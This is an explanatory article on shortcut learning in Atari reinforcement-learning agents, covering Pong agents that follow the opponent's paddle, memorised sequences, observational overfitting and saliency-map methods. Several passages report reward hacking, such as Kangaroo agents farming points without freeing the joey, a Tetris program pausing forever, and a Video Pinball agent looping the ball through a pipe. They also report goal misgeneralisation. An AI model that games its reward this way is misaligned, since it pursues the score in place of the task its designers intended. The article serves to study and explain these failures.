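# Shortcut learning in Atari reinforcement-learning agents: how policies come to rely on the wrong cues

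## How Atari agents learn from the screen, and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning happens when a trained system learns a decision rule that works only because of an incidental regularity in its training data. The rule fails when that regularity is absent, even if the task is otherwise the same. Programs that learn to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, are convenient for studying this because the games are small and a researcher can name every object on the screen, change one, and see whether the program still plays well.

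These programs learn by trial and error with a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Some score far above human players. A high score shows that a program picks useful actions, but not which parts of the picture those actions depend on.

### From screen to action

The standard software for such experiments is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built around an emulator of the old console and described in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. At each step, the learning program, called an agent, receives an observation, which is one image of the game, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The agent then chooses one of 18 actions (the joystick has nine positions, each with or without the button). The emulator moves the game forward, and ALE returns a reward, usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame. This repeats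 until the game ends. The agent receives no labels showing which pixels are a ball and which are a wall. Its policy is the rule by which it turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

The policy is usually a neural network that receives a reduced version of the image. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) set the common recipe, which is to convert the image to greyscale, shrink it, crop it to 84 by 84 pixels and stack the four most recent frames, giving 28,224 brightness values. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, but the network can infer velocity from several, as the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Most set-ups also repeat each chosen action for four frames, and since the console draws 60 frames a second, the stack covers about a fifth of a second of play.

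The original ALE was fully deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produced the same game. An agent could memorise a good sequence of moves and score well without using the screen at all, as *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out. The usual remedy, sticky actions, comes from *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). At each step, with a probability normally set to 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence soon stops working. Sticky actions affect an agent that watches the wrong object much less, because it can still react to whatever that object does next.

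### Two ways of learning a policy

Value-based agents learn to predict reward. The best known is DQN, short for deep Q-network, which has one output for each action. The output estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves that let it explore. To improve an estimate, the training procedure compares it with a better-informed one,

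r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that actually arrived, s′ is the next observation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount a little below 1. It then nudges the network towards that target. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested several descendants of DQN. C51 predicts a whole distribution of future rewards where DQN predicts an average, MDQN adds a term that discourages premature certainty about the best action, and i-DQN learns a chain of estimates in which each one serves as the target for the next.

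Policy-gradient agents choose actions using probabilities that their network outputs directly, without comparing predicted values. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. These agents usually have a second output, the critic, which provides that expectation by estimating how much reward is still to come; the part that chooses actions is the actor. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how much a single update can change the policy. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the game at once and corrects for some copies running a slightly outdated policy.

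The differences between these methods affect how fast and how steadily an agent learns, but none of them, in its ordinary form, contains a term that rewards the agent for using one object on the screen over another. Blüml and colleagues evaluated agents with a standard training budget of 200 million frames, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at normal speed, so a lack of practice is not the obvious cause when something goes wrong.

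### Pong and its scores

Pong is a simplified version of table tennis with three moving objects: the agent's paddle on the right, a computer-controlled opponent's paddle on the left, and a ball. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, which documents the version most researchers now use, lists six actions in the reduced set of controls. They amount to three movements (stay, up, down), each with or without the fire button.

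In Pong, a player scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. Papers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so scores run from -21 to 21 (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*). A score of 18 means the agent won 21 to 3.

The opponent in Pong follows a fixed script and does not learn. According to Blüml and colleagues, it moves its paddle down when the ball is below the paddle and up when the ball is above. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good clue to the height of the ball, and much of the research on shortcuts in the game relies on this fact.

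Raw scores from different games are not comparable, since a good result is 18 in Pong and several thousand in Kangaroo. Researchers therefore rescale them so that random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) lists Pong scores of -20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human. An agent that scores 18 is 38.7 points above random play, and the human is 35.3 points above it, so the agent's gain over random play is about 110% of the human's.

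Under this formula, a perfect 21 in Pong comes to only 118%, so a strong agent has almost no room to score higher. An agent that breaks even with the opponent already gets 59%. The human reference is also one fixed number per game. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), whose *Agent57* presented the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games of the usual set, acknowledge that the reference scores may understate what people can do. More importantly for shortcut learning, the formula measures only results, so two agents that both score 110% may be using quite different parts of the screen.

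### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Most rules don't fit the training data. Some fit it but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on those new examples too and fails only when examples differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule still works there.

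In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the answer, which showed that it had learned to rely on position.

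An agent that trains on Pong and is then tested on more Pong is like the network tested on new pictures in the old layout. The games are new, but every regularity of the training game is still there. Atari research has mostly tested agents this way, and such tests cannot show whether an agent learned a shortcut or the intended rule. To find out, researchers have to break the regularity while leaving the task intact.

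Psychologists ran into the same problem more than a century ago with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof before audiences in Germany. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst published the explanation. Questioners unintentionally tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when the horse reached it, and the horse stopped tapping when they relaxed. It gave 50 right answers out of 56 when it could see the questioner, but 2 out of 35 when it could not. It also needed a questioner who knew the answer. Geirhos and colleagues list the "Clever Hans effect" among the older names for shortcut learning. Critics later objected that Pfungst had only removed the cue. He never managed to make the horse answer wrongly by acting out a false cue, which would have tested the explanation more directly. The same choice between removing a cue and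 making it misleading comes up again with Pong.

People decide which rule counts as the intended one, and the data can't settle it. Geirhos and colleagues describe it as "in the eye of the beholder". In Pong as Atari programmed it, moving to where the opponent's paddle is may be a sound way to meet the ball. It is a shortcut only relative to what a person would call playing Pong, which is returning the ball wherever it goes and whatever the opponent does. That standard seems reasonable, but because people choose it, anyone who claims that an agent has learned a shortcut should state which regularity the agent relies on and what the intended rule was.

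### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and fragility

Several other failures look like shortcuts from the outside, and a falling or suspicious score does not by itself tell them apart.

In reward hacking, the reward reinforces behaviour that nobody wanted. Kangaroo is the standard Atari example. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to free her joey, but punching the monkeys on the way earns more points overall than climbing does. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents that averaged 2,777 points, about 91% on the human-normalised scale, without completing the level. Such an agent is collecting the points the game awards, not misreading the screen, and it would go on doing so if every incidental pattern in the game disappeared. Reward hacking therefore needs a different fix from shortcut learning. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance between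 mother and joey, the agents completed the level.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent but pursues a different goal once conditions change. Delfosse and colleagues use the term "goal misalignment" for a side-goal that coincides with the real one during training but differs from it afterwards. Suppose the joey always sits at the top left during training, and a researcher then moves it to the right. An agent that still dodges the coconuts, climbs every ladder and reaches the empty top-left corner has kept all its skills but has the wrong destination. By contrast, a Pong agent that can no longer get its paddle to the ball when the opponent is invisible has lost the skill itself. But the Pong agent could also be described as having had the goal of lining up with the opponent all along, and Delfosse and colleagues call this case both misalignment and shortcut learning.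 Deciding which description is better requires watching what the paddle does, because the score alone is not enough.

An agent can also fail just because its input is unfamiliar, which is a real defect but involves no misleading cue. *JAXtari* (2026), a recent rebuild of the ALE that makes games easy to alter, includes a version of Pong with a navy-blue background. An agent might win on the usual background and lose on this one. The background never varied in training, so it cannot have told the agent where to move, and the ball still relates to the paddles as before. The simplest explanation is that the network's calculations went wrong because it had never received a ball against that shade. Blüml and colleagues are less strict. They also treat failures under colour changes as flawed reasoning, because people cope with these changes easily. But this shows only that the altered game is no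 harder for people, and does not identify a cue that the agent was wrongly relying on.

Researchers often use the term "shortcut learning" more loosely than these distinctions suggest. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a form of it, citing a Tetris program that paused the game forever to avoid losing. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the term outside games, to agents that pick a software tool because of superficial wording in a prompt. The narrower sense is more useful for Atari because each kind of failure needs a different test and fix.

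### Which paddle, and what "attends" means

Accounts of Pong agents often say that they attend to "the paddle", which can refer to either of two findings. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found an agent whose decisions, as the ball came towards it, depended on little besides its own paddle. Any agent has to take account of its own paddle in order to place it, so the surprising part is how little the ball mattered. Delfosse and colleagues found agents that used the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball, although a player can return the ball without ever seeing the opponent's paddle.

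"Attends" is also a technical word here. Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small patch of the image at a time and measured how much the network's outputs changed. The agent "attends" to a patch if blurring it changes the outputs a lot. This does not imply that the agent looks at, notices or experiences anything.

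## Why training can reward the wrong cue

Reinforcement learning changes a policy only through the reward its actions earn. If two policies take the same action in every situation during training, they earn the same reward, and the training signal does not favour the one a person would call correct. This is nearly the case in Pong, where the opponent's script keeps its paddle near the height of the ball, so a policy that follows the paddle can act much like one that follows the ball.

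### Two policies with the same return

Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent's paddle. The policy "go to b" moves the agent's paddle towards the ball's height, and "go to e" moves it towards the opponent's. The return J of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average over a game. Suppose that b = e in every state the agent meets in training. Both policies then choose the same action in the opening state, which leads to the same next state, where they choose the same action again, and so on until the game ends. Therefore

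J(go to b) = J(go to e).

For any number α, the policy "go to αb + (1 − α)e" earns the same return, but only α = 1 ignores the opponent. More practice on the same game doesn't help, because it adds no state in which b and e differ. Switching to another algorithm doesn't help either if it also learns from reward alone.

In Pong, only the policy of following the ball counts as the intended rule. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a player can win by looking at the ball and its own paddle, without using the opponent's position or the score, because the opponent follows a fixed policy. Knowing the opponent's position might still help an agent aim its shots.

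*Spurious Tool Use* describes the problem in terms from supervised learning, with the training examples divided into groups, one for each combination of correct answer and spurious cue. Ordinary training minimises the average error, R_avg, which can be low even when the error in the worst group, R_max, is high. The gap R_max − R_avg measures how much the model relies on the cue. In Pong, the high-error groups would be the states where the ball is high and the opponent is low, or the reverse. These states hardly occur, so they contribute almost nothing to the average error.

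*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied games with many levels, some of which separate the true goal from a proxy. When training drew levels at random, agents learned the proxy if the separating levels were too rare. The alternative was to let an adversary choose levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return. In most cases, the adversary picked separating levels more often than chance would, and agents learned the true goal even when those levels were rarer. In a maze called Cheese in the Corner, 1% of levels being separating levels was enough for every method of this kind. Standard Atari training has no such adversary and uses one version of each game. A researcher could also separate the true goal from the proxy by rewarding the agent for staying near the ball, which a later section examines.

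### What settles the tie

If reward doesn't decide between b and e, something else about the network or its input must. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of tie in image classifiers. They trained networks on images in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cue each network had learned, they then tested it on images that mixed the cues, for example the colour of class 1 with the shape of class 2. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33.3% when shape does.

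When several cues predicted the label equally well, networks consistently preferred some over others. On simple drawn shapes, three quite different kinds of network all scored near 100% on colour, and the order in which networks learned the cues varied little over ten random initialisations. When the researchers left colour out of the comparison, networks favoured size instead. The researchers' explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. These networks were classifiers learning from labelled pictures, and most Atari agents receive greyscale images anyway, so the preference for colour is not evidence about Pong agents. Atari agents could plausibly still have consistent preferences among equally predictive cues.

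Models can also over-rely on a feature that is more available but less predictive than another, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The finding matters for Pong because the opponent's paddle is slightly less predictive than the ball.

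A toy calculation shows how availability can do this. Suppose a linear model computes its target height as w₁b + w₂(ce), where c is the strength with which the opponent's position enters the input, relative to the ball's. Start both weights at zero, set b = e throughout, and train by gradient descent towards the correct height. Every update changes w₁ and w₂ in the ratio 1 to c, and learning stops when w₁ + cw₂ = 1. The opponent's share of the final answer is then

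c² / (1 + c²).

When the two cues have equal strength, the model relies on each for half of its answer. If the opponent's position is twice as strong as the other cue, the model relies on it for 80% of the answer, and if it is three times as strong, for 90%, even though both cues are perfect and the reward is identical. A real Pong network is not linear, and nobody sets the cues' relative strength by hand. But the opponent's paddle is 16 pixels tall and the ball only a few, so the paddle could plausibly be the stronger signal in a shrunken greyscale image.

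### How closely the opponent follows the ball

Delfosse and colleagues measured how nearly b = e holds by letting an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recording both heights every 10 frames, which gave about 10,000 pairs. The Pearson coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits, was 99.6%. The Spearman coefficient, which does the same for ranks, was 99.5%. Kendall's coefficient, which compares the ordering of every two moments in the sample, was 96.4%. This means that when the ball was higher at one moment than at another, the opponent's paddle was too in about 98% of cases. The match is not perfect because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay.

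Delfosse and colleagues suggest that an agent uses the paddle instead of the ball because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle does not, which makes the paddle the more dependable feature. Flicker is a known quirk of the console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* explains that the phosphors of 1970s televisions faded slowly, so a game could draw an object in every other frame without a player noticing. Emulated frames have no afterglow, so the object is missing from every frame in which the game doesn't draw it.

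The explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete. The usual preprocessing for pixel-based agents merges two successive frames to remove this flicker. The agents whose decision rules first revealed the shortcut also worked from object positions rather than pixels. They received these positions from *OCAtari* (2023), a tool that can read them from the console's memory, where screen flicker should make little difference. Giving an agent a list of objects doesn't remove the correlation either, as *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out, because the correlation comes from the opponent's script, not from how the screen is drawn.

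One limitation of the coefficients is that they come from random play. A random player loses nearly every point, so the sample consists mostly of serves and missed balls, with few long rallies. A trained agent hits steep shots that the opponent fails to reach, and at those moments b and e differ. The correlation over a trained agent's games is therefore probably lower. This may matter less than it seems, because the ball is then moving away from the agent, which doesn't need to be anywhere in particular. The correlation just before the ball reaches the agent's side is more relevant, and random play gives only a rough idea of it.

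### What following the opponent would cost

A correlation of 0.996 is hard to picture, so here is an illustrative calculation, not a measurement, of how well an agent would do by copying the opponent's height. Delfosse and colleagues give the range of a paddle's vertical position as 34 to 190, a span of 156 pixels. Heights spread evenly over that span have a standard deviation of 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. If e predicts b with correlation 0.996, the typical error that remains is

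45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels.

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so if its centre moves to the predicted height, it still touches the ball when the prediction is off by up to 8 pixels. Eight pixels is about two standard deviations of the error. If the error is normally distributed, it stays within that range about 95% of the time, so "go to e" would return roughly 19 balls out of 20 without using the ball's position.

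The result rests on several assumptions:

- Ball and opponent both spread evenly over the whole range of 34 to 190.
- The error is normal, centred on zero and equally large everywhere on the screen.
- The correlation from random play also holds when the ball reaches the agent.
- The agent's paddle always gets to its target in time.
- The ball is a point. (Its real size would make the agent's job slightly easier.)

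A 5% miss rate does lower the score, though. As an invented example, suppose that each time the agent hits the ball, it wins the point with probability 0.2 and the opponent otherwise sends the ball back. An agent that never misses then wins every point, while one that misses 5% of balls wins a point with probability 0.19/(1 − 0.76), about 79%, and so wins the game by roughly 21 to 5 or 6. The two agents therefore earn different returns, and the difference is large enough to influence training.

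But an agent can do better than copy the opponent's current height. The opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so its paddle tends to be too low when the ball is rising and too high when the ball is falling. An agent can infer the direction of this error from the paddle's movement across recent frames. Aiming slightly ahead of the paddle would remove part of the 4-pixel error, and occasionally correcting from the ball's position could remove more. The two cues in Pong can therefore be treated as nearly tied, since following the ball earns slightly more reward but the opponent's paddle may be the more available cue.

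### Memorised games and sticky actions

Agents can also score well for the wrong reason when a game is deterministic. If the game always unfolds identically, the right action depends only on how much time has passed, so an agent can use any cue that indicates the time instead of the ball.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* demonstrated the extreme case with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of all the histories it has tried, repeats the best one found so far, and now and then inserts a random action to look for something better. It does not learn to interpret the picture. The paper compared it with DQN after 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions:

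| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

When the games were deterministic, the Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores changed little. A milder remedy also discussed in the paper is to begin each game with a random number of idle moves. This stops an agent from replaying one fixed sequence, but everything after the start remains deterministic, and methods like the Brute still do well.

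Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in Pong. They made the game fully deterministic, ended it after the first point, and added a progress bar at the top of the screen that counted frames. One agent received only the bar, with the ball and both paddles hidden. The researchers measured regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In training, the agent's regret was 0.023, so it played almost perfectly. When they inserted between 1 and 21 idle moves at the start without advancing the bar, its regret rose to 0.954.

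Another of their agents received only the playing field. It trained in the same deterministic game and could have memorised it too, but its shortfall from the shifted starts was 0.001, so determinism does not always lead to memorising. An agent that received the field, the bar and some decorative images had a shortfall of 0.655, even though the field alone would have been enough.

Greydanus and colleagues used determinism to explain why their own Pong agent's decisions depended so little on the approaching ball. Since the ball and opponent move deterministically, they reasoned, the agent needs little information from any single frame, and it had learned a precise series of actions that ended in a shot the opponent could not return. The agent also had a memory that carried information from earlier frames, which would make it less dependent on seeing the ball in the current one. This hypothesis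 predicts an agent that needs little from the current frame, whereas the hypothesis about the opponent's paddle predicts one that depends on the wrong object in that frame.

Sticky actions discourage memorised sequences but not copying the opponent. They disturb the agent's paddle without affecting the opponent's script, so e remains close to b. Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents with a sticky-action probability of 0.25 and still found them helpless when the opponent was invisible. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report a similar collapse when the opponent stands still after returning the ball. A later section describes these tests.

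### Observational overfitting

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) formalized the general problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They started with Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the character earns reward for the distance it runs to the right. Saliency maps of a trained agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. An agent trained on only the scoreboard still reached the target reward of 5,000 on the training levels. When the researchers covered the scoreboard during normal training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The agents had been using the timer to measure their progress, which worked poorly on new levels.

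In the formal version, a game has an underlying state s, such as the positions of the objects, and fixed rules for how s changes and what earns reward. The agent never receives s itself. It receives an observation

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f turns the state s into features that look the same on every level, such as the character and its enemies. The function g_θ turns s into features whose appearance depends on the level number θ, such as scenery that scrolls as the character advances. The function h combines the two into one image. Because g_θ also depends on s, the scenery carries information about the state, and a policy can use it to play well on the levels it was trained on. Observational overfitting is the resulting loss of reward on new levels, where the rules are the same but the scenery encodes the state differently.

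Song and colleagues first worked this out for a linear controller, whose action is a matrix multiplied by the observation. With a single training level, infinitely many controllers are optimal, because a controller can take a fraction α of its action from the useful features and 1 − α from the scenery and earn the same reward for any α. In a simplified one-step version, they proved that gradient descent cannot remove the scenery component introduced by the random starting weights. In simulations of the full problem, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of scenery features.

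In the same study, the shape of the network also affected generalisation. Adding linear layers to a linear controller reduced the gap between training and test performance, even though it gave the controller no new abilities, since the product of several matrices is just another matrix. Bigger networks often generalised better on simple control tasks too, depending on the task and the type of unit. A harsher test hid the useful features and left only the scenery, so a network could succeed only by memorising each level's encoding. The small convolutional network from the DQN work could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The deeper IMPALA network could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version could not memorise even 2, despite having more parameters. On this task, at least, the bigger networks were worse at exploiting the wrong features.

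Their comparison on CoinRun, a platform game with many generated levels, is the closest practical example of the equal-return argument. They trained 16 network designs on 100 levels, and 13 of them reached the same rounded training score of 10. On new levels those 13 scored from 3 to 6.5, so it was impossible to tell from the training score which would do well. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly concludes from this line of work that many policies may fit the observed data, but few capture how the game works.

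Hüyük and colleagues also applied the scheme to Pong. They placed abstract images next to the playing field and computed them from the positions of the ball and paddles, using one of two formulas chosen at random for each game. An agent trained with these images but without the progress bar played almost perfectly, then fell short by 0.642 when the formulas changed. Nearly all of that shortfall came from the part of the network that picks actions. Retraining only that part restored the agent's play, so the part that processes the image had kept what the agent needed.

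Ordinary Pong fits the framework only partly. It has one level, and training on a single level leaves the most room for a wrong solution. But the opponent's paddle is part of the underlying state and hits the ball back, so freezing it changes the rules of the game. Song and colleagues' definition does not cover that change. It does cover making the paddle invisible, which changes only the observation.

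### From possible cues to actual ones

These arguments show that a Pong agent could learn to follow the opponent, the ball, a blend of the two or, without sticky actions, the clock, and that its score might be much the same in each case. They don't show which of these a particular network learns. Song and colleagues' results suggest that this can depend on the number of layers, and in the toy calculation above it depends on how strongly each object registers in the input.

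The main cue an agent relies on can change during training. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked how strongly agents in three custom versions of Pong attended to each object as they learned. In all three, attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own. A researcher could therefore correctly identify different main cues in the same agent at different points in training. Two of the versions had a second ball and looked alike but gave reward differently, and their agents ended up concentrating on different balls.

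## What saliency maps show about the cues agents use

A Pong agent's reward may not show whether it follows the ball or something that moves with the ball, so researchers examine the trained network. Their most common tool is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that the network's output is most sensitive to, or the parts that a method assigns most of the output to. These two measures can rank the same objects differently.

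### Three ways to make a map

The simplest maps use gradients. For each pixel, they show the derivative of the network's output with respect to that pixel's brightness, or how fast the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels, so these maps take little compute, but they are often noisy. Greydanus and colleagues also object that changing a frame along the gradient tends to produce an unrealistic image. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It weights each of the small feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer by that map's average gradient, then adds them up.

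Perturbation methods change part of the image and measure what happens to the output. To test position (i, j) in the frame I_t, Greydanus and colleagues construct

Φ(I_t, i, j) = I_t ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I_t) ⊙ M(i, j).

Here A(I_t) is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M(i, j) is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades to zero over several pixels, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one soft, blurred spot. The saliency of that spot is

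S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I_1:t) − π(I′_1:t)‖²,

where π stands for the scores the actor gives each action before it converts them into probabilities. I_1:t is the sequence of frames so far, and I′_1:t is the same sequence with the spot blurred in the latest frame only. The researchers tested one position every 5 pixels, which comes to 256 blurred versions of an 80 by 80 frame. They made a second map in the same way for the critic. The two maps usually marked very different regions, so an object can matter a lot to the predicted reward and little to the choice of action.

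Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output instead of measuring how it changes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied it to Atari agents. The method starts with the network's output, for example the predicted reward of the chosen action, and passes this quantity, called relevance, backwards one layer at a time. Neuron i receives

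R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of neuron j in the layer above, z_ij is how much neuron i contributed to activating neuron j, and the sum over k covers all the neurons that feed into j. If a neuron has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. In the basic form of the method no relevance disappears on the way, so the pixels' relevances add up to the output.

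These methods can disagree. Suppose a network computes 2b + e, and at some moment b = 1 and e = 3. The gradients are 2 for b and 1 for e, so b looks more important. LRP assigns 2 of the total output of 5 to b and 3 to e, so e looks more important. Setting b to zero changes the output by 2, and setting e to zero changes it by 3. Squaring and halving these changes, as in the formula above, gives 2 for b and 4.5 for e, so e again looks more important. All three results are correct, because a small change in b has the larger effect, but e contributed more to this particular output.

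### A Pong agent whose map showed its own paddle

Greydanus and colleagues trained their Pong agent for 40 million frames with A3C, an actor-critic method in which many copies of the agent play at once. It beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached the agent, the saliency map marked the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the agent hit the winning shot, the saliency centred entirely on the ball. These maps suggested that the researchers had been wrong to think, from watching the games alone, that the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top.

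The researchers attributed this to the game's determinism and concluded that the agent had overfitted to this particular opponent. But the agent's recurrent memory could also explain it. Its network received one frame at a time, and a layer of 256 memory units carried information from one frame to the next.

The formula blurs only the latest frame, so whatever the network had stored about the ball's earlier positions stayed intact. An agent that had followed the ball across the screen could work out roughly where it must be now, and would hardly react to a blur over it. The agent's own paddle is harder to predict. During training, the agent draws each action at random from its probabilities, and the network's only input is the picture, so the latest frame is the best evidence of where the paddle has gone. We might therefore expect a bright paddle and a dim ball whether the agent plays Pong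 as intended or repeats a memorised sequence.

Greydanus and colleagues made a first attempt to measure the role of memory by reducing the values in the memory units by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most immediately before the ball touched the paddle. This would fit an agent that uses its memory of the ball's path to place the paddle. The researchers call the result preliminary, though, because any disturbance might affect the policy most at that moment. Blurring the ball in every frame of a rally would be a better test, since the memory would then contain no clear view of the ball.

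The bright ball after the winning shot is also hard to interpret. The researchers point out that neither paddle can change the outcome by then. The agent's action scores still respond to the ball, so a map can show strong sensitivity even when the agent's choice of action has no effect on the point.

### Later maps of Pong

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, used Grad-CAM to compare two A3C agents. One had trained for 500,000 frames and averaged 14.99 points over 100 games. The other had trained for at least 40 million frames and scored the maximum 21 points in all 100 of its games. The less-trained agent's maps highlighted the ball in several frames where the agent was moving up to meet it. The better agent seemed to ignore the ball most of the time. It won every point after the first with the same high shot,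 which bounced off the wall and down past the opponent, and then it withdrew to the lower right corner.

This is better evidence for a memorised routine than the own-paddle map is, mainly because of the scores. An agent that always wins 21 to 0, in a version of the game without sticky actions, may well be repeating the same actions. The maps add less, because they may not show what such an agent relies on in its own games. One of the researchers played a game by hand to supply the frames, so that neither agent's habits would bias the sample, but an agent with a fixed routine would seldom reach those positions itself. Weitkamp and colleagues also print a Pong map that marks both paddles and, faintly, the whole field except the ball. They list it among the ambiguous results.

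In Delfosse and colleagues' maps of PPO and DQN agents, by contrast, all three moving objects were bright: the ball, the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle. They describe this as consistent with Weitkamp and colleagues' findings, though Weitkamp's maps are more mixed. The difference from the own-paddle map may come partly from the networks. The PPO agents had no recurrent memory and received a stack of four frames, so they could infer the ball's position and direction only from those frames.

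The saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a person might conclude that the agent follows the ball, positions its paddle and aims past the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues say the maps suggested sensible reasons of this kind. But the same agents played no better than chance once the opponent was invisible, as a later section describes. Delfosse and colleagues say this calls into question both the faithfulness of such maps, meaning whether they reflect the network's real computation, and their granularity. The concern about granularity is better supported, because the maps did mark the opponent's paddle, which the agents depended on, but did not show whether the agents used it to choose a target or to locate the ball.

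### Breakout, Pinball and changes during training

Maps can also be compared across training, to find out when an agent starts to use an object. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. They trained six DQN networks and saved 200 snapshots of each, one per epoch of 100,000 updates. Every snapshot then received the same recorded frames, 500 from early in a game and 500 from late in it. For each object they computed

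relative relevance = (relevance on object / relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object).

A value of 1 means that the object gets only as much relevance as expected from its area. Without dividing by area, the ball would look unimportant because it covers few pixels.

The ball's relevance rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle's rose a few epochs later. After roughly 40 to 50 epochs, their maps began to highlight the tunnel, a gap at the edge of the wall that lets the ball get above the bricks and score rapidly. The maps for a network with only one fully connected layer never highlighted the tunnel. That network also never learned to dig one and returned only about three in four balls, so in this case the maps reflected real differences in how the agents played.

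Gradient maps of the same six networks looked different, with the brightest areas near the ball but not on it. The researchers explain that a gradient indicates where the ball would have to be to change the prediction most. The gradient maps did not mark the tunnel at all, so someone with only these maps would have missed the change in strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer LRP because its maps are clearer, but a clear map could still be inaccurate. The stronger argument for LRP here is that the agents really were digging tunnels.

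In Video Pinball, an agent with above-human scores had learned to play without the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. First it sent the ball through a pipe on the right four times, which earns an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to the left and bounced it through another pipe indefinitely. The LRP maps marked the ball, the pipes and the icons that count the passes, but not the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that an observer with a map can notice this strategy from one game, but would have to watch many more without one.

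The Pinball agent's behavior is closer to reward hacking than to shortcut learning. The pipes do award the points, and nothing in the maps suggests the agent mistook one object for another. A real pinball machine would probably tilt, and so would an updated version of the game, but that would be a change in the rules.

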